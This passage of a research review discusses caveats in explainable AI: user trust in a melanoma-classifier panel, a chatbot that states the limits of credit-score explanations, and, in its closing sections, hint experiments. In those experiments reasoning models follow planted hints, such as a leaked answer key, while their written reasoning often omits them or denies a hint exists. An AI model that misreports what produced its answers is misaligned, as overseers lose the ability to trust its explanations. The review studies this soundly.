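- The saliency map highlights what most influenced the melanoma score, using Integrated Gradients.

*SkinSplain* (Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues, 2025) describes an interactive version of the panel in which users can blur, rotate or brighten a photograph and watch the output change. In one example, changing the brightness of a blurred photograph shifted the highlighted area towards or away from irrelevant marks outside the mole. The experiment, however, used still images of the panel.

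All participants learned a rule of thumb for spotting suspicious moles, how to read the panel, and how accurate the system was overall. The low-information group saw no example predictions. One group saw two confident predictions, another saw two unconfident ones, and a full-disclosure group saw one of each. The limitation group also saw one of each, plus distorted copies of the photographs, which showed that small distortions can change the prediction and the explanation even when the mole is the same.

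People noticed the warning, as the limitation group averaged 3.99 on a five-point check of whether the introduction had covered limitations, compared with 3.40 for the others. But all five groups then read that AI and humans may reach verdicts by very different methods, and that this does not make the AI's verdicts less valid. That reassurance may have weakened the warning.

Each person then rated 15 cases from one of five sets. Every set included at least one missed melanoma, one false alarm and one prediction that was confident but wrong. In some cases, parts of the panel conflicted, for example when a melanoma score of 98 came with a reliability score of 11. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Their trust and trustworthiness ratings were almost identical, so the researchers combined them. A 30-item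 questionnaire measured general trust in the system before and after the task.

Nobody had to diagnose a mole or decide whether to see a doctor. The experiment therefore measured trust but not reliance.

### What counted as calibrated

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the system's performance. They compared trust with six benchmarks, including the system's overall accuracy and, for the cases a person had seen, its accuracy, recall (the share of melanomas it caught) and precision (the share of its melanoma warnings that were right).

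The case-by-case measure uses each person's average rating, so it can't show whether people trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones. Suppose the system is right in 10 of 15 cases, or 67%, and three imaginary participants rate it like this:

| Participant | Rating of the 10 correct predictions | Rating of the 5 wrong predictions | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates everything the same | 67 | 67 | 67 |
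| Recognises the errors | 95 | 11 | 67 |
| Trusts the errors most | 51 | 99 | 67 |

All three participants count as almost perfectly calibrated, but only one would know which verdicts to ignore. A caveat could make the third participant like the second without changing the result.

### Higher trust after a warning

The table gives the average ratings out of 100, before any adjustment for differences between people.

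| Group | Trust, case by case | General trust after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| Two confident examples | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| Two unconfident examples | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| Full disclosure | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Limitation | 73.1 | 75.2 |

People who read the warning trusted individual predictions 6.3 points more than the low-information group did, or 5.7 points more after the researchers adjusted for factors such as people's general tendency to trust AI (p = 0.027). They also estimated the system's accuracy 5.6 points higher (p = 0.013). On the general trust questionnaire, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 6.8 points to 4.4, which was no longer significant (p = 0.115). Since 4.4 is not far from 5.7, this is only weak evidence that the introduction affected one kind of trust and not the other.

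The low-information group also saw no examples, which accounts for much of the gap. The full-disclosure group is a better comparison, since it saw examples of both kinds but no distorted copies. The limitation group's case-by-case trust was only 1.9 points higher than that group's, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +7. The warning may therefore have raised trust, lowered it slightly or had no effect.

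The results for calibration are similarly mixed. The limitation group differed significantly from the low-information group in three of six analyses of case-by-case trust and four of six analyses of estimated accuracy. On the general questionnaire, it differed in three of six before the adjustment and in none afterwards. Ventura and colleagues write in the abstract that disclosing limitations "reliably" affects case-by-case calibration, but in the discussion they call the differences between the two groups "inconsistent", which describes the results better. The six analyses also reuse the same ratings with overlapping benchmarks, so their significant results are not independent confirmations.

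An effect on calibration is not necessarily an improvement, either. For these analyses, the article reports how many differences were significant and how much variance they explained, but gives the individual estimates only in a supplement. Whether the limitation group looks better or worse calibrated could depend on the benchmark, because the table's average of 73.1 is closer than 66.8 to any benchmark above 70 and further from any below it.

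More information may have led to too much general trust. After the adjustment, the low-information group's questionnaire score did not differ significantly from the classifier's accuracy on the cases people had seen, while the other groups' scores were significantly higher. But someone who scores 75% of the maximum on a questionnaire doesn't necessarily expect the system to be right 75% of the time.

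An earlier study had also found that disclosure can raise trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. Stating the model's accuracy increased people's trust in its predictions, even when the stated accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency.

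A warning might raise trust because people appreciate the honesty. The skin-lesion study's questionnaire belongs to a family of trust measures that include perceived integrity and transparency. Someone could therefore score higher on trust after reading about a system's faults and still expect it to make more mistakes.

### Fifteen cases without answers

The set of cases that people saw explained 30.6% of the variance in the calibration of case-by-case trust and 33.1% for estimated accuracy. The introductions explained only about 3% more for each measure. These figures are poor evidence for Ventura and colleagues' conclusion that hands-on experience influenced people most.

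Suppose the system is right about 70% of one set of cases and 50% of another, and everyone rates their trust in every prediction at 70. The distance between trust and accuracy is then 0 for the first set and 20 for the second, so the set explains all the variance in calibration even though nobody has learned anything from experience. If people's trust had matched the system's accuracy perfectly, the distance would be 0 for both sets and there would be no variance to explain. A better test of whether the cases influenced people is how much of the variance in trust ratings they explain. The set of cases explained 6.4% of that variance, and the introductions explained a further 5.4%.

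Participants also had little chance to learn from the cases. The researchers didn't tell them the correct diagnoses, so participants could only compare the system's verdicts with their own impressions. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people in this position rely on a model more when it agrees with them more often on decisions they feel confident about. Agreement was a poor guide here because participants had learned to assess moles only ten minutes earlier.

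Trust fell by about 0.2 points with each case, or about three points over the session. This small trend was no longer significant once the researchers included the introductions in the analysis. They found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but they could not test this directly because their models of calibration over time did not give usable estimates.

In earlier experiments, people did get feedback. For *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 Americans to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Participants made a guess, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions.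 Halfway through the 40 cases, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before the feedback, the stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variance in how often people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer. After the feedback, it explained 1.4%. At first, people followed the model much more often if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate, but those who had read 60% or 70% followed it about as often as those given no figure. Lai and Tan had found that stating any accuracy increased trust, but Yin and colleagues did not.

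Feedback on a model's performance can weaken the effect of its stated accuracy without removing it. In a second experiment, with 757 people, some participants had a model that was right only 55% of the time in the first half, and the others had one that was always right. After feedback on the weaker model, people told it was 90% accurate no longer followed it significantly more than people told it was 60% accurate. With the perfect model, the stated accuracy still made a difference. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, it made a difference after feedback even for a model that had been right 55% of the time, perhaps because the two stated accuracies were further apart, at 50% and 90%.

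Yin and colleagues also explored why people changed their minds. Participants seemed to trust the model more if it had been more accurate than they were, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. An app that overstates its accuracy might therefore lose the trust of people it could help.

Someone checking a mole at home with an app is in much the same position as the participants in the skin-lesion study. The app can't show her a feedback screen, because it has no confirmed diagnoses to compare its results with. She may learn whether a result was right only from a doctor, if at all, so what she reads at the start may matter more than it did in the dating experiments.

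### A limit of the model or of the explanation

The warning about distorted photographs covered limits of both the model and its saliency maps. If a slight blur changes the melanoma score, the model is fragile. If the saliency map changes too, it may be correctly showing that the model now depends on a different part of the photograph. Katzke and colleagues interpret their brightness example as evidence that the model itself had changed how much it focused on irrelevant marks.

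A map can also change when the prediction does not. Integrated Gradients multiplies the slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so a brighter pixel can get a larger attribution even if the slope stays the same. For example, a model might take two pixels and subtract the right one's brightness from the left one's, with a black baseline (brightness 0).

| Photograph | Left pixel | Right pixel | Model's output | Attribution, left | Attribution, right |
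|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Brightened | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.6 |

The model responds to both pixels exactly as before and gives the same output, but both attributions have grown. Someone who saw only the two maps might think the model had become more sensitive to these pixels. A caveat about this limit of the explanation would need to include examples in which the map changes but the output doesn't.

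A test of such a caveat would also need to include a question about the map. All three sliders in the skin-lesion study were about the prediction, so the results can't show whether the warning changed how people read the explanation. A participant could have stopped trusting the highlighted areas but still trusted the melanoma score.

The reliability score also complicates the comparison, because every group saw this caveat about each prediction. The experiment therefore tested whether a general warning adds anything to a more specific one. People who had no such score might respond more strongly to the general warning.

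### Lessons before use

A company could teach people how machine learning works instead of disclosing a particular limit. Chiang and Yin (2022) gave lay people short lessons like this before they used a model. An interactive lesson about the specific model led people who were good at the task to rely on the model less where they could do better themselves. The lessons did not change how much people who were worse at the task relied on the model.

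*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial that helped people who overrated their own ability but could make reliance on AI less appropriate among people who underrated theirs. Giving every user the same introduction may therefore help some and mislead others.

Lai and Tan studied fake hotel reviews again, this time with Liu, in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020). They trained people with tutorials built from a model's explanations. Participants found the tutorials useful but could not see why the model treated certain words as signs of a fake. Adding guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly increase trust. People did trust the model's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, but the calibration measure in the skin-lesion study can't detect that difference.

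### Telling people where a model fails

More specific information might be easier to use. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people which kinds of case a model gets wrong. They recruited 225 online workers to identify fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or name birds. Some worked alone, some saw predictions from an AI, and some saw the same predictions with a description beside each difficult case, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The descriptions appeared during the task, not before it.

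The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose its mistakes in advance. They told participants that it was 90% accurate. It got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only two of five cases in one difficult group and one of five in another.

People who had the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. The difference was not significant on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. These comparisons combine the benefit of the descriptions with the benefit of the AI. People who had both were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had only the AI in any of the three tasks.

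The clearest benefit was on five pictures of woodpeckers. People working alone could usually tell red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, but people who saw the AI's predictions often accepted its mistakes. A description warning them that the AI confused the two species significantly improved their accuracy on these pictures.

The descriptions did not help people with the difficult hotel reviews, although in theory they should have been even more useful there. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the model classifies 20% of a certain kind correctly, the opposite answer is correct for the other 80%. Someone who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the difficult ones would have got 26 of 30 right, compared with 22 for someone who always followed it.

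Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know whether to override the model even when they knew it was probably wrong. People working alone identified only 56% of the reviews correctly, so rereading a review helped little, whereas they could check for a woodpecker by looking at the picture again. A description ending with "so choose the opposite answer" might have worked better for the reviews, but the experiment did not test one.

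The descriptions did not significantly change participants' reported trust in the AI or how helpful they found it. A study that measured only stated trust would have missed the improvement with the woodpeckers. The skin-lesion study could have missed a similar benefit, because its participants did not make any decisions.

### A warning people can act on

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that such descriptions be simple, cover common or serious failures, and help people decide whether and how to override a model. The warning about distorted photographs was simple and concerned a serious problem, but participants couldn't act on it because they couldn't retake a photograph or tell which of the 15 verdicts a slight blur would have changed. The courtroom warnings that left people's bail decisions unchanged also gave them nothing they could act on.

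A mole app could turn the same limit into instructions. Katzke and colleagues cite research in which ink marks from surgical pens changed an AI's predictions, so the instructions could cover those too. With an invented threshold, they might read:

> Wipe off any ink and take two photographs in daylight. If the two melanoma scores differ by more than 20 points, do not rely on either. If the highlighted area lies mostly outside the mole, take another photograph. A highlighted area inside the mole does not mean the score is right. Show a doctor any mole that is changing, whatever the score.

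The third and fourth sentences are about the explanation. They show the user how to use the map to spot one kind of error, and tell her not to treat a sensible-looking map as confirmation.

The app could also run part of this check itself by making ten slightly rotated, blurred or brightened copies of each photograph and reporting how many of them changed the verdict. Unlike the warning in the experiment, this number would differ from one mole to the next. The check would not catch every error, because a model can make the same mistake on all ten copies.

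The woodpecker result is a slight reason to expect instructions like these to work better than a general warning. To test this directly, researchers could give one group the instructions and another the general warning, and let both groups take their own photographs. They could then count how many of the classifier's wrong verdicts each group rejects, and how many of its correct ones.

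## Stating the limit when the user asks a question

People read the warning about distorted photographs before they saw any verdicts. A chatbot can instead state a limit when someone asks a question that can't be answered from the explanation on the screen. Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that does this, the Explanation Navigator, after interviewing nine people to find out how misreadings arise.

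### Nine people and three explanations

All nine had applied for a credit card before, and none had formal training in machine learning. They looked at the case of Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network with six inputs, such as his on-time payment rate and his number of loans, had given him a score of 31 out of 100.

The interviewees saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. After two minutes with each, they answered four questions using only that explanation: which three inputs mattered most, whether a particular input had helped or hurt Alex, whether raising it would raise his score, and what he could change to reach 50. None of the three explanations gives enough information to answer all four questions.

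People generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When it didn't show the answer, they rarely noticed. They made an assumption about how the explanation worked and answered from that. Two of these misreadings were:

- All nine ranked the inputs by the shape of their ICE curves. One said that the on-time payment rate had the steepest curve, "so it affected the current result the most".
- Four treated the sign of an attribution as advice about which way to move. One saw that three inputs had contributed negatively and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

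Nadia's case shows why neither works. Across her ICE curves, income can move her score by up to 30 points and loans by up to 20, so someone who ranks inputs by the range of their curves would put income ahead of loans. In her attribution, loans (−4) rank ahead of income (−2). Someone who misread the signs would conclude that she should take out a fifth loan, when she needs to close one.

The interview questions may have encouraged some of this. Asking "Which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that the chart contains the answer, and a polite interviewee will try to find it. But in the later experiment, people without a chatbot seldom chose "cannot tell from this explanation", even though it was an option.

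### More explanations did not correct the mistakes

Next, the interviewees saw all three explanations side by side, so the answer to every question was on the screen. Many kept using whichever explanation they found most intuitive. One had used the ICE curves to rank the inputs, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the increases and decreases in the SHAP chart and ignored it.

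They then used an ordinary chatbot, which matched each question to an explanation that could answer it but never pointed out that the earlier explanation could not. The misreadings still often persisted. One person compared Alex's SHAP chart with a chart of what mattered across all applicants and found it "very confusing" that the rankings differed. Another read about feature attributions but still preferred to get the ranking from ICE curves, because the curves also showed what would happen after a change.

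These results count against an idea the group had published a year earlier. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, proposed pairing explanations so that each fills the gap that people misread in the other. They defined what explanation *Y* adds to explanation *X* as

*H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *H* is the amount of understandable information in an explanation and *I* is the overlap between the two. The overlap should be small, so that *Y* isn't a repetition, but not zero, or people can't connect the two. One of the recommended pairs was a counterfactual with a feature attribution. The interviewees had exactly that pair in front of them, along with the ICE curves, and still misread them.

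Nine interviews is a small sample, and all participants went through the stages in the same order. By the time participants saw the explanations together, they had already defended their answers aloud to a researcher, which may have made them less willing to change their minds.

### What makes an explanation leaky

Xuan and colleagues take the word "leaky" from software. In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote about leaky abstractions, tools that hide complicated machinery until something happens that users can't understand without knowing about the machinery. For example, a file on a distant server looks like any other file until the network fails.

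Similarly, Nadia can see without knowing how SHAP works that card use pulled her score down further than loans did, but she needs that knowledge to see that she can't use the chart to decide whether to close a loan. The chart is therefore leaky for the second question but not the first, and it does harm only when someone guesses the hidden details.

Bove and colleagues sorted failures of explanation into those caused by the system and those caused by the user. A leaky explanation involves both, which suggests telling people the hidden detail that bears on their question as a remedy. But the interviews don't establish that the hidden detail is the cause. Testing that would require comparing people who know how a chart works with people who have only been told what it can't answer.

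### Four steps and a knowledge base

The Navigator starts by showing one explanation, and handles each question about it in up to four steps:

1. Work out what the user wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can supply it.
3. If not, state the limit and the reason for it.
4. Show an explanation that does answer the question, and say why it is suitable.

If the explanation on the screen is sufficient, the system answers from it and skips the last two steps. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, interprets the question and words the reply, while ordinary programs calculate the scores and draw the charts. The language model doesn't have to work out the limits for itself either, because the researchers wrote them into a knowledge base. It describes the purpose, mechanism and boundaries of each type of explanation, along these lines:

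| | Feature attribution | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What pushed this applicant's score up or down, and by how much | How this applicant's score changes as one input changes |
| Mechanism | Compares the applicant's details with an average applicant | Tries different values of one input and keeps the rest fixed |
| Boundaries | Does not predict the effect of a change | Cannot rank the inputs by importance |

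Suppose Nadia has her attribution in front of her and asks whether she should take out another loan, since her loans lowered her score. The system would recognise a question about the effect of a change, find that an attribution can't answer it, and reply with something like this:

> This chart doesn't show how your score would change if you had more or fewer loans. It compares you with our average applicant, who gets 4 more points for loans than you do. The curve below does show it, because we changed only your number of loans and calculated your score each time. A fifth loan would leave your score at 40, but with three loans you would score 50, which is enough for approval.

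The first three sentences are a caveat about the explanation, and the rest gives her what she wanted. She needs to read only the one limit that affects her plan.

The reply can only be as good as the knowledge base. If Ines had asked how much she needed to earn, the system could have drawn an ICE curve for income that reached 100 points at $48,500. She might then have made the same mistake, unless someone at the lender had added a note about new jobs to the knowledge base.

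Xuan and colleagues' account of what ICE curves can answer has a similar gap. All nine interviewees assumed that they could combine the gains from several curves to find a way for Alex to reach 50. The researchers list this assumption under a question that ICE curves support, but the inputs of a neural network usually interact, so the gains may not add up.

The language model also sometimes chooses the wrong tool. In a check of 100 questions that people typed into the full system, it chose the right tool for 83. People asked about 12 questions each, so a typical user would have encountered about two wrong choices. A newer model would probably do better, but the check covered only the choice of tool, not whether the system stated the limits correctly.

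### What refutation texts suggest

The design draws on educational research into refutation texts, which state a common mistake, say that it is wrong, and give the correct information, often with a reason. Rich, Van Loon and colleagues (2017), in *Belief in Corrective Feedback for Common Misconceptions*, give the example of the belief that red enrages bulls. A refutation text would call this belief false and explain that bulls can't see red, and that they charge because the matador seems threatening. According to one theory, reading the mistake beside its correction brings both to mind together, so the correction can override the mistake when the question comes up again.

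*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Refutation texts improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other texts on the same subject. The average reader of a refutation text therefore did better than about 64% of those who read another text. The advantage didn't vary detectably with the topic, the readers' level of education or the delay before the test.

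But the effects varied a lot for other reasons, and the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26. Danielson and colleagues left out studies of interactive teaching, such as a dialogue with a tutor, so we can't tell from their average how well a chatbot would work.

Xuan and colleagues rely particularly on Rich's experiments for the principle that a correction should come with an alternative. In the first experiment, 62 people judged whether common beliefs were true. After each mistake, half learned only that they were wrong and what the right answer was, while the other half also read an explanation of up to three sentences. A week later, those who had read the explanations had corrected more of their mistakes, apparently because they found the feedback more believable.

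The extra sentences in that experiment correspond to the Navigator's third step. "Bulls can't see red" explains why the belief is false, just as "it does not test what would happen" explains why Nadia's reading is false. The fourth step instead answers the question that led her to misread the chart. Rich's results therefore support giving a reason for a limit more directly than they support adding another chart.

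It is uncertain whether giving a reason makes a correction more effective. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, a review of attempts to correct false beliefs about the brain, describes an experiment by Lithander and colleagues in which the sentence "This statement is false" worked as well as a refutation with an explanation, both a week and a month later. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, refutation texts did no better than standard texts that gave medical students the answer and an explanation. Misconceptions were also harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. That could be a problem for charts, because people in the group's earlier experiment were overconfident when they misread an explanation.

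### The experiment with 316 people

To test the Navigator, the researchers recruited people online, most of whom knew little about AI or credit applications. They randomly gave each person either feature attributions or ICE curves, in one of three versions:

- The explanation with a brief note about what it shows, and no chatbot.
- The explanation with a restricted chatbot that carried out only the first three steps, so it stated limits without offering an alternative.
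- The explanation with the full Navigator.

Everyone first looked at two sample applicants. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Then everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of the questions, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

Nobody had a chatbot during this test, so people couldn't simply look up the answers. The table gives the share of correct responses.

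| | No chatbot | Limit stated | Limit stated and alternative shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions, feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Unanswerable questions, ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Answerable questions, feature attribution | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Answerable questions, ICE curves | about 76% | about 72% | about 89% |

(The figures in the last row follow from the paper's overall scores for ICE curves.)

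For questions that the explanation couldn't answer, all the differences between versions were statistically significant. Without a chatbot, people with feature attributions did about as well as random guessing, which would get roughly 28% right. Stating the limits helped, but people still missed about half of these questions with attributions and two thirds with ICE curves. Even with the full system, they gave a definite answer to more than a third of them.

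### Whether people just learned to say "cannot tell"

A chatbot that keeps pointing out limits might simply make people cautious. Someone who chose "cannot tell" every time would get all the unanswerable questions right and all the answerable ones wrong.

With feature attributions, the full system raised recognition of unanswerable questions from 28.7% to 65.7%. To achieve that by caution alone, people would have had to switch 52% of their other responses to those questions to "cannot tell". Doing the same on the answerable questions would have cut their score there from 67.6% to about 33%, but it actually rose to 80.4%.

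| | Expected score on answerable questions, from caution alone | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, limit stated | 48% | 79% |
| Feature attribution, alternative also shown | 33% | 80% |
| ICE curves, limit stated | 59% | about 72% |
| ICE curves, alternative also shown | 36% | about 89% |

Indiscriminate caution therefore can't explain the results. It may have had a small effect on people who had ICE curves and heard only about limits, the one group whose score on answerable questions fell, from about 76% to 72%. A drop that small in a group of about 50 people could also be chance.

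People might still have learned which kinds of question should be answered "cannot tell". The test used the same five kinds of question for both applicants, and the page that introduced the chatbot suggested similar ones, such as whether a better on-time payment rate would increase the applicant's score and whether the chart showed what mattered for applicants in general. Someone could have answered much of the attribution test correctly by remembering that the chart doesn't show the effects of changes or what matters for other people.

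That is useful for a refused applicant to know, and a good printed caveat would be meant to teach the same thing. But the test doesn't show that people could recognise a limit they hadn't been told about, for example that the chart can't show whether they would manage to repay the loan.

The format of the test matters too. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, people who read refutation texts wrote better explanations than people who read other texts, but did no better on true-or-false questions. If Xuan and colleagues had asked people why a chart couldn't answer a question, they might have found a different benefit, or learned that some people had memorised the right response without understanding it.

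### The comparisons that are missing

People without a chatbot finished in about 10 minutes on average, compared with about 16 for the others, and were not told to look for the explanation's limits. Either difference could help explain their lower scores, so the gains of 37 and 44 percentage points over this group probably overstate the effect of the Navigator's replies.

The two chatbot groups are much easier to compare. They had the same instructions, spent a similar time chatting (6.4 and 7.4 minutes) and asked a similar number of questions (11.4 and 12.1). Showing an alternative explanation raised recognition of unanswerable questions by 16 points for attributions and 26 for ICE curves. This is good evidence that the fourth step helps. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast makes people notice what the original explanation leaves out. For example, seeing a curve that answers her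 question about loans may help Nadia remember that her attribution didn't answer it.

The evidence for the caveat itself is weaker. The researchers gave no group a chatbot that offered alternatives without stating limits, because that version had failed in the interviews. The evidence that the Navigator needs its third step therefore comes mainly from nine people. The group that heard only about limits did better than the group without a chatbot, but it also had more time and encouragement to think about them.

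Nor did any group of participants receive a note stating the same limits up front. The researchers argued in their 2025 paper that nobody could list everything an explanation leaves out without overwhelming the reader. But the unanswerable questions in this test covered only three kinds of missing information for each explanation, which would fit in two or three sentences above the chart. Comparing such a note with answers given on request would show whether it helps to wait until someone asks.

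The experiment also didn't test people before they used the chatbot. Some may never have formed a wrong idea, because the system told them about a limit before they had thought about it. The results therefore show that people who had used the Navigator made fewer mistakes, but not that it corrected existing mistakes, which were the problem in the interviews.

### A chart that seems less detailed

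People who saw feature attributions rated the chart lower for sufficient detail when their chatbot only stated limits than when they had no chatbot (p < 0.05). They rated it significantly higher with the full system than with the chatbot that only stated limits. Ratings from people who saw ICE curves showed no such differences. For both types of explanation, people found the full system more useful than the chatbot that only stated limits.

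The chart lacks details that people want, and those who had heard about its limits were better able to judge it, so their lower rating is not a good reason for a company to avoid disclosing limits. The higher rating with the full system is harder to interpret, because the question was about the original chart, which was the same for everyone. Some people may have credited the chart with information that came from the alternative explanation.

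The Navigator didn't significantly change how easy people found the explanations to understand. A survey only about ease would therefore have missed the large difference in what people thought they could learn from the explanations.

The 2025 paper warned that disclosure might also erode trust, and included a plan to study trust and mental effort. The 2026 experiment measured neither. It didn't test reliance either, because participants didn't have to decide whether to follow the model or act on an explanation. A person who has learned that a chart can't show which way to move might look for better information, give up on the explanation, or stop believing the score.

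### Later decisions, and people who never ask

People took the test right after using the chatbot, but a refused applicant may act on an explanation weeks later. The average effect of refutation texts doesn't seem to depend on the delay, but individual results differ. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* describes an earlier experiment in which refutation texts corrected teachers' misconceptions about education, but the effects disappeared within a month. The texts also did not change the teachers' intention to use methods based on those misconceptions.

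Xuan and colleagues didn't test experts, who might ask questions that the current knowledge base can't handle, such as whether a chart shows interventional or conditional SHAP values. Experts could still benefit from a system like this. It might have helped the expert in the Titanic study who couldn't tell whether a SHAP value was a slope.

The system's main weakness is that it states a limit only in reply to a question. In the experiment, 77.5% of the questions went beyond the explanation on the screen, which suggests that the system would have many chances to help. But participants were required to ask questions and knew they were looking for limits, whereas an applicant who feels sure she understands her chart has no reason to open the chat window.

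Ines, for example, thought she knew what to do. A lender could reach people like her by having the chatbot ask what they plan to change. The Navigator can already recalculate a score after several changes at once. If Ines said she was about to change jobs, the program could recalculate her score with the new salary and zero years in the job, and warn her before she resigned.

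## Caveats on language models' accounts of their own reasoning

Ordinary programs draw the Explanation Navigator's charts, but a chatbot asked to explain one of its own answers writes the explanation itself, the same way it writes everything else. Nothing checks that explanation against the computation that produced the answer. A LIME chart may describe a model badly, but its bars come from running the model on altered inputs.

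To prepare materials for an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why "no" was the correct answer to a factual question, and separately why "yes" was. It wrote a fluent paragraph for each. Neither paragraph could describe how ChatGPT had reached its answer, because the researchers had chosen the answer. Such text gives reasons to believe an answer, which may be good or bad, but it isn't evidence of what produced the answer.

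Reasoning models also write out their reasoning at length, in a "chain of thought", before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model processes it as it continues writing, but the size of the effect varies. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer depended heavily on the task. Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), cites other research in which measurements of models' internal activity suggested that they often settle on an answer early and then keep writing.

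### Planting a hint

Researchers can't see directly what produced an answer, but they can add a cause of their own and look for it in the reasoning:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

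Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023. According to Young, they showed that models were swayed by suggested answers and by patterns in the position of the correct option, yet never mentioned these influences in their reasoning. The best-known later version is Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, which used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer and a leaked answer key. By Young's account, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of completeness. Some reasoning even included a denial that there was a hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) quotes a model that wrote "I don't see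 any hints in this question" when it had used one.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using the same six kinds of hint. The share of hints they acknowledged ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, probably in part because Young used more explicit hints and broader criteria for an acknowledgment.

The result also depends on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young scored the same cases in two ways. In one, Young asked another language model whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, Young first searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgment.

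| Hint | Reasoning relied on the hint | Mostly phrase matching |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but the second model judged the argument to depend on the professor's opinion in only about half of the cases. Suppose the reasoning reads, "The professor suggests C, but let's work it out," and then derives C. A reader would naturally conclude that the professor's suggestion had made no difference.

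People who read only the final answer learn even less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. The true gap may be smaller, because the search counted common words such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to occur by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer.

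### What a mention proves

Even when a model's reasoning mentions a hint, the hint may not have affected the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested two older models on 1,500 questions with biasing text. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning acknowledged the bias in 75% of cases and GPT-4o's in 13%, but the bias turned a right answer into a wrong one only 18 times for Claude and 19 times for GPT-4o. The reasoning acknowledged the bias in 10 of those 18 cases for Claude and four of the 19 for GPT-4o. Someone who distrusted every answer whose reasoning acknowledged the bias would have rejected many sound answers and still missed 23 of the 37 that the bias made wrong.

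A high rate of acknowledgment also doesn't show that the stated reasoning is complete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model may report the planted hint and leave out other factors that mattered. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the opposite objection to hint tests, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable if "faithful" means that whatever the model does state is accurate. Ines's counterfactual was accurate in that sense, though it left out her years in the job. The omission matters to a reader who wants to know everything that swayed an answer, whether or not the reasoning counts as faithful.

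### Influences in newer models

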